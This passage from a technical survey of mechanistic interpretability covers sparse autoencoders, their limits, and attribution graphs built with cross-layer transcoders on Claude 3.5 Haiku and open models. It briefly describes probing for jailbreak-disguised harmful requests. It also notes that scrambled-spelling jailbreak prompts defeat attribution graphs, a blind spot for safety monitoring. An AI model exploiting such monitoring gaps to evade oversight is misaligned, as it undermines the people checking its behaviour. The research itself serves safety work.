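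Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to abstract concepts such as security flaws in code. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

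Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reduced this share to 7% in a GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million features, trained on 40 billion tokens. Reconstruction improved predictably with dictionary size, but larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. By mid-2024 it was clear that SAEs could run on the biggest models and find many features a person could recognise.

### Sparse feature circuits

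Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, were the first to join these dictionaries to automated search. They trained SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each activation then splits exactly into

$$x=\sum_i z_i\,d_i+b+\varepsilon(x),$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Because nothing is missing from this sum, the features and the errors can all serve as nodes in a graph of the model. Marks and colleagues estimated how much each node affected the output with the same gradient approximations that EAP and EAP-IG use, kept the nodes above a threshold, and did the same for the connections between them. Attribution graphs later kept the idea of error nodes.

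The test task was subject–verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which calls for "does" rather than "do". From the third layer onwards, fewer than 100 nodes in the feature circuits accounted for most of the model's performance. Circuits built from single dimensions of the hidden vectors, which the paper calls neurons, needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half of it. Human raters also found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. Studies of raw MLP neurons have since disputed whether neurons needed untangling.

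Marks and colleagues then used the features to repair a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it mostly learned gender. On balanced data it got the profession right 61.9% of the time. A person looked through the features the classifier relied on and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession, which raised accuracy to 88.5%. Retraining then raised it to 93.1%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. Circuits of heads and MLPs don't offer this kind of control, because switching off a head also removes everything else it does.

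The error nodes were the weak point, since they made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations and have no interpretation. Removing the residual-stream errors severely degraded the model's performance. The hand-annotated circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so its readable account of how the model tracks the subject's number covers about a fifth of the performance.

### Why "loss recovered" flatters a dictionary

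To see how much an SAE leaves out, researchers run the model with $\hat x$ in place of $x$ and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Many papers report the result as loss recovered,

$$1-\frac{L_{\text{SAE}}-L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. In the residual stream, that wipes out everything the model has computed so far, so the denominator is enormous. Say a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 with the SAE and to 12 with zeros. The SAE scores 98%. A far worse SAE that pushed the loss up to 3.0 would still score 90%.

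Small differences in loss can also represent a lot of training, because each further improvement takes more computation than the last. If lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 took ten times as much training, an SAE with 98% loss recovered that raises it back to 2.2 has undone nine-tenths of that training. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts as well as the one with the SAE inserted. For their 16-million-feature dictionary, this was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, although the dictionary scored 98.2% on loss recovered.

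The 10% figure refers to training compute, not to the share of GPT-4's workings that the dictionary captures. A model trained on a tenth of the compute has still learned most of what the full model has, and an SAE could lose many rare features while barely affecting the loss, since common features matter most for prediction. The measure also requires a family of smaller models for comparison, which most researchers don't have. But it does show that the error is large, even with one SAE at one layer. A circuit needs dictionaries at many layers, where the errors can build up.

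*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), which also cites the 10% figure, addresses the reconstruction error by adapting the language model to its SAE. This is a drawback for reverse engineering, because the dictionary then describes a slightly altered model.

### Dark matter

Gao and colleagues found that their scaling curves fitted much better if they assumed some error would remain at any dictionary size. They suggested that the activations might contain structure of another kind, in the extreme case plain noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder directly, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 (Google's open models with 2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the linear map $B$ that best predicts an SAE's error from the activation itself:

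$$x-\hat x = Bx + r(x).$$

The linear part of the error, $Bx$, and the nonlinear part, $r(x)$, may have different causes. If a dictionary has no feature for Korean text, its error on Korean text contains the Korean direction, in proportion to how strongly that direction is present in $x$. A linear map can approximately recover this from $x$, so $Bx$ can contain ordinary features that a bigger dictionary would learn. Missing features don't explain $r(x)$ as easily.

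About half the error was linearly predictable, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear function of $x$ explaining 70–95% of its variance. Large and small SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

With the number of active features held fixed, larger dictionaries had less total error. In the two middle layers with the most available SAEs, the nonlinear part of the error stayed nearly constant as a share of the activation's variance, even over several orders of magnitude in dictionary size. It fell somewhat in other layers, where fewer SAEs were available. Engels and colleagues extrapolated the constant trend to still larger dictionaries, which nobody had trained.

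They also checked whether the nonlinear part really differed from the linear part, and found modest gaps. New SAEs trained on each part left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part, and the features from the nonlinear part were about five percentage points less interpretable. A better encoding procedure lowered the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely reduced the nonlinear part, so poor encoding can't be its main cause. Putting the nonlinear part back into the model restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise either.

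For middle layers and this kind of SAE, the result counts against the claim that understandable parts make up the whole network, though other tools might still explain the rest. Dictionaries for neighbouring parts of the model could predict up to about 10% of the total error, so circuit research could trace the origin of some of it. One test supported the idea that features are directions. If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular directions, a linear function of the activation should predict its squared length, and one did so almost perfectly.

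### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary could also reconstruct activations well but divide them into the wrong features. Bricken and colleagues had noticed feature splitting, in which one feature becomes several as the dictionary grows. With 512 features, one responded to base64. With 4,096, three did, and they seemed redundant until the team looked more closely. One responded more to letters, one more to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features and that smaller ones give a coarser summary of it.

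Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a less benign version when they looked for features that track a word's first letter. In one Gemma SAE, a feature fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature dedicated to that word fired instead. The dedicated feature's direction included a small "starts with S" component, and it fired about five times as strongly as the general feature would have, which compensated for the component's small size. Switching off the dedicated feature removed the model's knowledge of the first letter, but had little effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

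Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and the training objective favors it. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions $p$ and $c$, both with strength 1 when the word is "short". Two separate features rebuild $p+c$ with activations of 1 and 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature with direction $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ rebuilds it just as well with an activation of $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The SAE therefore reduces the penalty by merging the two and leaving the general "starts with S" feature inactive on "short". In a simulation with four known features, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, it merged them.

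This is a serious problem for circuits, because a person who read the label "starts with S" would have no reason to suspect the exceptions. The researchers found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Newer designs may reduce it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who are otherwise pessimistic about SAEs, say that Matryoshka SAEs have made substantial progress by changing the training loss.

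### Another random seed, another dictionary

If there is one correct set of features, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should find largely the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order. They paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize the overall match, and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

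Separate training runs shared 42% of their features for a small Pythia model and 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features were still easy to interpret, so a single run leaves out interpretable features.

Agreement depends on how the SAEs are set up and trained. SAEs with the older activation penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported over 90% agreement using that penalty and smaller dictionaries. Longer training also increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Bricken and colleagues' correlation of 0.72 is compatible with these findings because they used a small dictionary and let several features share the same closest match.

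Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose the activations, not an exhaustive list of what the model uses. This is considerably weaker than the first claim of *Zoom In*. Each dictionary might still be a partial sample of one real but very large set of features, as Bricken and colleagues' conjecture suggests. Individual features could then be genuine even though no dictionary is complete. But two researchers who trained their own SAEs could draw different circuits for the same behaviour, as already happens with circuits of heads and edges.

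### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the kind of control that the dead-salmon paper recommends. They compared SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on randomised versions of those models. They used a common automated score, in which one language model writes an explanation of a feature from texts that activate it, and a model then uses the explanation to judge which highlighted words really activated the feature. In many settings, the SAEs from randomised models scored about as well as those from the real ones, and measures of reconstruction were often similar too. When they instead gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the score fell to near chance.

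A random network can score highly because its layers can preserve much of the structure already in the text, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word and a model can explain it correctly. Heap and colleagues' data also show a difference that the scores did not capture. Features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they became more abstract, whereas those in the randomised models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Bricken and colleagues had found that scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer models, and the gap in Heap and colleagues' results was likewise larger for small models. Karvonen and colleagues had found much more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess than in random ones.

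The experiment therefore casts more doubt on the score than on the features. Gao and colleagues had already pointed out that an earlier score of this type can reward explanations that are far too broad. For example, "stop" scores well as an explanation for a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop".

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so recovery was possible. Three other modern designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of them found only 3. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs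 explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

This makes it hard to treat the variance explained in real models, such as the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet, as evidence that the features are the right ones. However, the simulation assumes that features are unrelated to each other, which is probably not true of real features.

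On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions that had partly random weights. The results were close on all four standard measures:

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

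The "random" dictionary that came so close on reconstruction was only partly random, because each feature's direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random start stayed at 0.8 or above. A feature could therefore reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to its start. That is a lot of learning in a space of over 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions have a similarity near zero. Other versions fixed the decoder or encoder directions completely. These results, like Heap and colleagues', show that good scores on the usual measures aren't enough to validate a dictionary. Whether trained dictionaries are any closer than random ones to what the model uses remains open.

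### Do the features help with anything?

Because there was no list of true features to check against, Smith and colleagues tested in 2025 whether SAEs did better than simpler tools at a practical task, using Gemma 2 9B to detect users with harmful intentions. Some of these users tried to disguise their requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The important test was on datasets and jailbreaks that the detector had not been trained on. The team expected SAEs to do better there, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

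An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using one SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A detector using about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction, not just on a few features. These also did worse on new material than probes on the original activations, which suggests that the dark matter, the part of the activations the SAE failed to reconstruct, contained information about harmful intent that a safety team would want.

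The SAEs did prove useful for finding flaws in the training data, such as formatting that gave away which prompts were harmful, but even this advantage may be small. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simple methods that used no SAE, both for spotting such flaws and for other tasks where SAEs had looked promising. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they reported that an SAE's apparent gains repeatedly vanished once they found a strong method to compare it with.

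Smith and colleagues gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority but did not conclude that SAEs were useless. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single feature for it. A probe also learns from labelled examples of what it must detect, while an SAE has to serve for everything. The probe's advantage limits what we can infer from the test about circuit research, where researchers often don't know what to look for.

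This sort of exploration is where SAEs have remained in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes how its researchers look for conversations in which a model behaves worryingly, see which features are active, and use those features to monitor other conversations or build attribution graphs. They found this unwieldy because even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of which concern only syntax or particular words.

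A project in Anthropic's fellows programme averaged activations over a whole conversation turn before training the SAE. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. They were worse for identifying the right turn among ten, with 74% success compared with 95% for ordinary features, which often record exact words.

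## Attribution graphs on a production model

A sparse autoencoder splits the activations at one point in a model into features, but it doesn't show how features in one layer produce features in a later one. The MLP layers in between are non-linear, so the effect of one feature depends on what else is active. Marks and colleagues had estimated such effects with gradients. Ameisen and colleagues instead replaced the MLPs with features trained to reproduce their outputs, which made the effect of one feature on another linear. They developed the method mostly on a small 18-layer research model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

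### From transcoders to a replacement model

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but a different target. It takes the input $x$ of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}\approx \mathrm{MLP}(x).$$

Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder. Each feature has an encoder vector, which is the pattern it responds to, and a decoder vector, which is what it adds to the residual stream.

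Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues had built similar graphs in 2024 with a separate transcoder for each layer. But models often repeat the same information in layer after layer, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for every repetition. One possible reason for the repetition is that the residual stream grows in size on its way through the model, so an early signal fades in relative terms unless later layers boost it. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

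$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $a^\ell$ holds the activations of that layer's features. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero. With $y^\ell$ for the MLP's real output, training minimises

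$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. The second term is the sparsity penalty. Because tanh levels off, a feature that is already strongly active costs hardly any more when it becomes stronger still, which reduces the shrinkage that Gao and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

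Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku. An average of 88 features were active on each token in the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, and 235 in the largest for Haiku.

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the CLT gives the replacement model. Its attention layers run as usual, but each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it, and the errors can build up. The best version for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. This excluded easy tokens and all of the original's mistakes, so the 50% figure doesn't estimate agreement on ordinary text.

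Since a replacement that disagrees half the time is a poor basis for studying a particular answer, the team builds a corrected copy for each prompt, the local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream.
2. They use these recorded values as constants in the copy.
3. At every layer and token position, they add the error $\varepsilon=y-\hat y$, the part of the MLP's output that the CLT failed to predict.

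The copy now matches the original exactly on that prompt, but it would do so with any CLT, even one with random features, because the errors correct for whatever the features get wrong. To judge the features, researchers have to look at how much of the computation runs through the errors and how the copy behaves when something changes.

### Building a graph for one prompt

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. A feature gets a separate node for each token position where it is active. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

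$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t}\big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\!\top}J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\,W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

The first factor, $a_s$, is how active the source is. The second, the virtual weight, measures how well what the source writes matches the pattern the target responds to. $J$ is the linear map from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$. It adds up every route through the residual stream and the attention heads, with the attention patterns held fixed.

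In the main example in Ameisen and colleagues' paper, the 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the name of an invented organisation, with "DAG". One edge in the graph runs from a feature for the word "Digital" to a feature at the last position, labelled "say D_", that promotes acronyms continuing with D. The following calculation uses invented numbers, assumes that the residual stream has only two dimensions, and ignores the rescaling.

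1. The "Digital" feature, in layer 1, has an activation of 4. Its decoder vectors are $(1,0)$ for layer 1 and $(0.5,\,0.5)$ for layer 2, which add up to $(1.5,\,0.5)$.
2. A single head, in layer 3, carries information from "Digital" to the last position, and gives "Digital" 0.6 of its attention. Its OV circuit moves the first number to the second place and drops the rest. What arrives is $0.6\times(0,\,1.5)=(0,\,0.9)$.
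3. The "say D_" feature, in layer 4, has the encoder vector $(0.2,\,1)$. Multiplying this by $(0,\,0.9)$ gives a virtual weight of 0.9.
4. The edge is $4\times0.9=3.6$.

All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied. If the "Digital" edge contributes 3.6 to "say D_", "in an acronym" features contribute 1.4, and an error node contributes −0.5, the total is 4.5, and the "Digital" edge supplies 80% of it. That edge would have been 1.8 if the head had given "Digital" 0.3 of its attention instead of 0.6, but the graph doesn't show why the head gave it 0.6.

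In the real graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter in the right place, and from there to "say DAG" features and the output. The word "National" has almost no influence. The team suspected that it matters mainly by influencing attention, which the method cannot show.

Only about a hundred features are active per token, but even a short prompt can have millions of edges between them. To decide which ones to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into every node so that they sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, then

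$$B=N+N^2+N^3+\cdots=(I-N)^{-1}-I$$

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. By default, the team keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This removes around nine nodes in ten. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The next step is to label the remaining features and group those that have the same role in the prompt. For example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered here, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. The team merged such features into a "supernode". The diagrams in both papers show supernodes and the main connections between them.

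### Testing the graph on the original model

Because the graph describes the corrected copy, researchers check it by changing features in the original model. For the acronym, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied all the activations in a supernode by −1 and measured the downstream effects. In the invented example, this would change the edge from 3.6 to −3.6 and lower the input to "say D_" from 4.5 to −2.7, which switches the feature off.

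The results matched the graph. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" group. Suppressing "say _A", which contained a single feature, had little effect on the answer at −1 but a clear effect at −5.

The experimental setup almost guaranteed some of this agreement. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so the team must choose a range of layers for each intervention. They fix the MLP outputs within that range at precomputed values, and they also fix the attention patterns. Under these conditions, the experiment is almost certain to reproduce a direct edge from one feature to the next. The informative results are the effects two or more steps later, especially whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

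The team also tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect on the output, and they often had to push features well beyond normal values. They suspected that their feature groups contained only part of each mechanism. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about the size of an effect, though they are good evidence about its direction.

### Three cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

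Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to this answer in the graph. In one, the model identified the state and then recalled its capital: "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The other was a learned association between the two cities, which appeared as direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

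When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. When they replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with these, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap is stronger evidence than suppression because it had to produce a particular answer, whereas damage to a model can produce many wrong ones. Swapping also worked for places that aren't US states, although some of the substituted features had to be activated more strongly.

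The second case is a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. The team had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of that line. These features influenced both the final word and the earlier word "like". When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a differently constructed line ending in "habit".

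Two further experiments tested this account. The team intervened at each token in turn, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 random poems, and the model ended the next line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It did so even when the word didn't rhyme, ending one line in "green" after a first line that ended in "light". But the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it studied. Either Haiku doesn't always plan ahead or the CLT lacks features for many of the words.

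In the third case, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs shared features that respond to a meaning in any language, and separate features tracked which language to answer in. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only ten survived pruning in all three graphs. When the team replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time. The team had to raise the replacement features to about four times their usual activation before the answer changed.

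That last graph is missing the most interesting part of the task, the step from "antonym" and "small" to "large". This step seems to run through changes in where attention heads attend, so the team added it to the diagram as a dotted line. The experiments support the claim that the concepts are shared between languages, but they don't show how the model turns an adjective into its opposite.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is an impression based on prompts they chose themselves, and they drew the published cases from the successes. They called these cases existence proofs and said that even in these, they had described only a small fraction of what the model does. The cases show that researchers can find an unexpected mechanism in a production model and predict the effect of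 changing it. Researchers had not done this for any production model with hand-built circuit analysis.

### How much the graphs capture

Most of the systematic measurements concern the smaller, 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues say when they switch to Haiku, so the figures below are for the smaller model unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Measurement | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same next token as the original, filtered prompts | 18-layer | About 50% |
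| Reconstruction error of the MLP outputs | 18-layer | 11.5% |
| Reconstruction error of the MLP outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Completeness score | 18-layer | 0.80 |
| Replacement score | 18-layer | 0.61 |
| Rank correlation between graph influence and the effect of removing a feature | 18-layer | 0.72 |
| Similarity in direction of a disturbance, one layer later | 18-layer | About 0.8 |

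The two scores in the middle of the table measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and tokens. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. If a chain runs from a token through two features to the output, and each node after the token gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node, completeness is 0.8 but the replacement score is only $0.8^3\approx0.51$.

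This explains much of the advantage of CLTs over per-layer transcoders. Completeness was almost the same for both, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the per-layer version. The average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 without it. Raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores. The CLT scores higher mainly because its paths are shorter, which is an improvement only if the original model doesn't need the missing steps.

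The correlation of 0.72 comes from an experiment on 20 prompts. The team removed each feature in turn from the original model and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. Influence has no sign, so the comparison used absolute values. The result shows that the graph is a fairly good guide to which features strongly affect each other, but the experiment didn't test whether the graph gets the sign of those effects right.

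In a more demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to the original model and its corrected copy, then compared how it spread through each. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of around 0.8, but the combined error in size and direction, normalised to the perturbation, was already about 0.4. The differences compounded with each further layer, and the size of the response became inaccurate faster than its direction. The team suspected that this was partly because the copy doesn't recalculate how much to rescale the residual stream after a perturbation.

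Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, but did no better on this test and in some respects did slightly worse. This counts against the hope that larger dictionaries will converge on the model's real mechanism. The successful experiments on poems and capitals don't contradict this result, because they disturbed whole groups of features and mostly checked whether the answer moved in the expected direction.

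### Errors, silent features and weights that hold for every prompt

Error nodes influence other nodes in the graph, but they have no inputs and no interpretation, so a path traced back to one ends there. The team could usually still find an interesting mechanism around them, but they couldn't when Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The CLT had seen little text like this in training. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often use such text, so the graphs are least informative on some of the prompts that matter most for safety.

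A second gap is that the graphs contain only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default when someone asks it a question, and features for well-known people and facts suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works if a researcher already suspects that something has been suppressed. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

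An explanation that holds for every prompt would need weights that don't depend on the prompt. For two CLT features, the obvious candidate is the part of the virtual weight that passes straight through the residual stream:

$$V_{st}=\Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell},\;W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}\Big\rangle.$$

This is close to what Olah and colleagues read from an image classifier, but here most of the weights mean little. Millions of features share the residual stream, so their directions overlap and nearly every pair has some weight between them. Many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games had no clear link to games. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together. Such weights, which researchers call interference,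 probably have no effect on the model's behavior.

To filter them out, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each weight by a measure of how active the source $s$ tends to be when the target $t$ is active:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}}=\frac{\mathbb E[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb E[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

The list for the game feature became much easier to read. But some connections with tiny weights now ranked near the top because the two features were so often active together, so the ranking now depended heavily on the co-activation statistics. *Circuit Insights* (2025) makes the same objection and adds that the result depends on which texts are used to collect those statistics. The filter also misses suppression, because if one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together and the formula gives their connection a value of zero. Neither the raw nor the filtered weights include effects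 that pass through attention heads, which vary with the attention pattern.

### The work that stayed with people

The computer calculated the edges and pruned the graph. Researchers chose the prompts, labelled and grouped the features, and picked the strength and layers of each intervention. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting experiments. The early circuit studies took much longer, as each was a research project in itself.

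The scores in the table don't measure errors in the feature labels. Many of Haiku's features respond to something much more specific than their label suggests. Even for addition, the team mislabelled several features from text examples, as they found when they later plotted each feature's response to every problem. They chose labels and groups before running the experiments on Haiku, which at least kept them from adjusting the groups to fit the results.

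The published diagrams also have no score comparable to the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit. Completeness and replacement scores apply to the computer-generated graph. Ameisen and colleagues left necessary but uninteresting parts out of the diagrams, such as the features that register that a prompt is about mathematics, and deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the remaining nodes could explain. Readers therefore have to judge the diagrams mainly by the interventions.

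### Replications on open models

Other researchers couldn't check the Haiku results directly, since Anthropic has not published the model's weights, but they could check whether the method worked on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a library that participants in the company's fellows programme had written for two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Anyone could make a graph through an interface on the website Neuronpedia.

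Later that year, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode, described the first results in *The Circuits Research Landscape*. They reported that Gemma 2 2B also goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, again with a shortcut alongside. For words that rhyme with "bent", they found a dedicated rhyme feature and several looser ones, for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". They could not tell whether the model combines these rough rules or whether the transcoder had split up a single rule. In many cases, errors took up so much of the graph that they could not follow the important paths.

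Goodfire used CLTs to revisit the greater-than circuit in GPT-2. On a prompt about a war that began in 1711, one feature was active only for start years ending in a number close to 11, and it promoted later years and suppressed earlier ones. Other features promoted large numbers regardless of the start year. One promoted even numbers when the start year was odd, which doesn't help with the task. Together, the features formed a collection of partial rules, many of them narrow. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had instead described a few MLPs that work on all start years. Both accounts could be right, since sparse training favours narrow features and a graph shows only the features active on one prompt. Goodfire's researchers suggested comparing graphs for many start years to find out.

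*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), the most direct follow-up to the poetry case, found mixed results in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It argued that a model is planning only if its internal representation of a future word both causes it to produce that word later and shapes the words that come before it.

Their simplest test was a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" if the model is going to say "accountant". Only the largest model chose "an" reliably. It had features for "accountant" that were active before the article, and removing them made "an" less likely. Multiplying such features by five greatly improved the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on sentences they had got wrong, so these models seem to have the same mechanism in a weaker form. Hanna and Ameisen also checked whether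 the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" directly. When they froze all the other features, the effect shrank considerably, so most of it must pass through those other features.

On rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen models found a rhyme more than half the time, and often had features for the rhyme before they reached it. But even the largest seldom prepared the line for a planned word, as Haiku had done with "rabbit". Planning a line backwards from its rhyme is therefore so far a result about one model, which outsiders cannot examine. The Qwen results don't refute the finding about Haiku, because Haiku is a different model and was studied with a different kind of transcoder.

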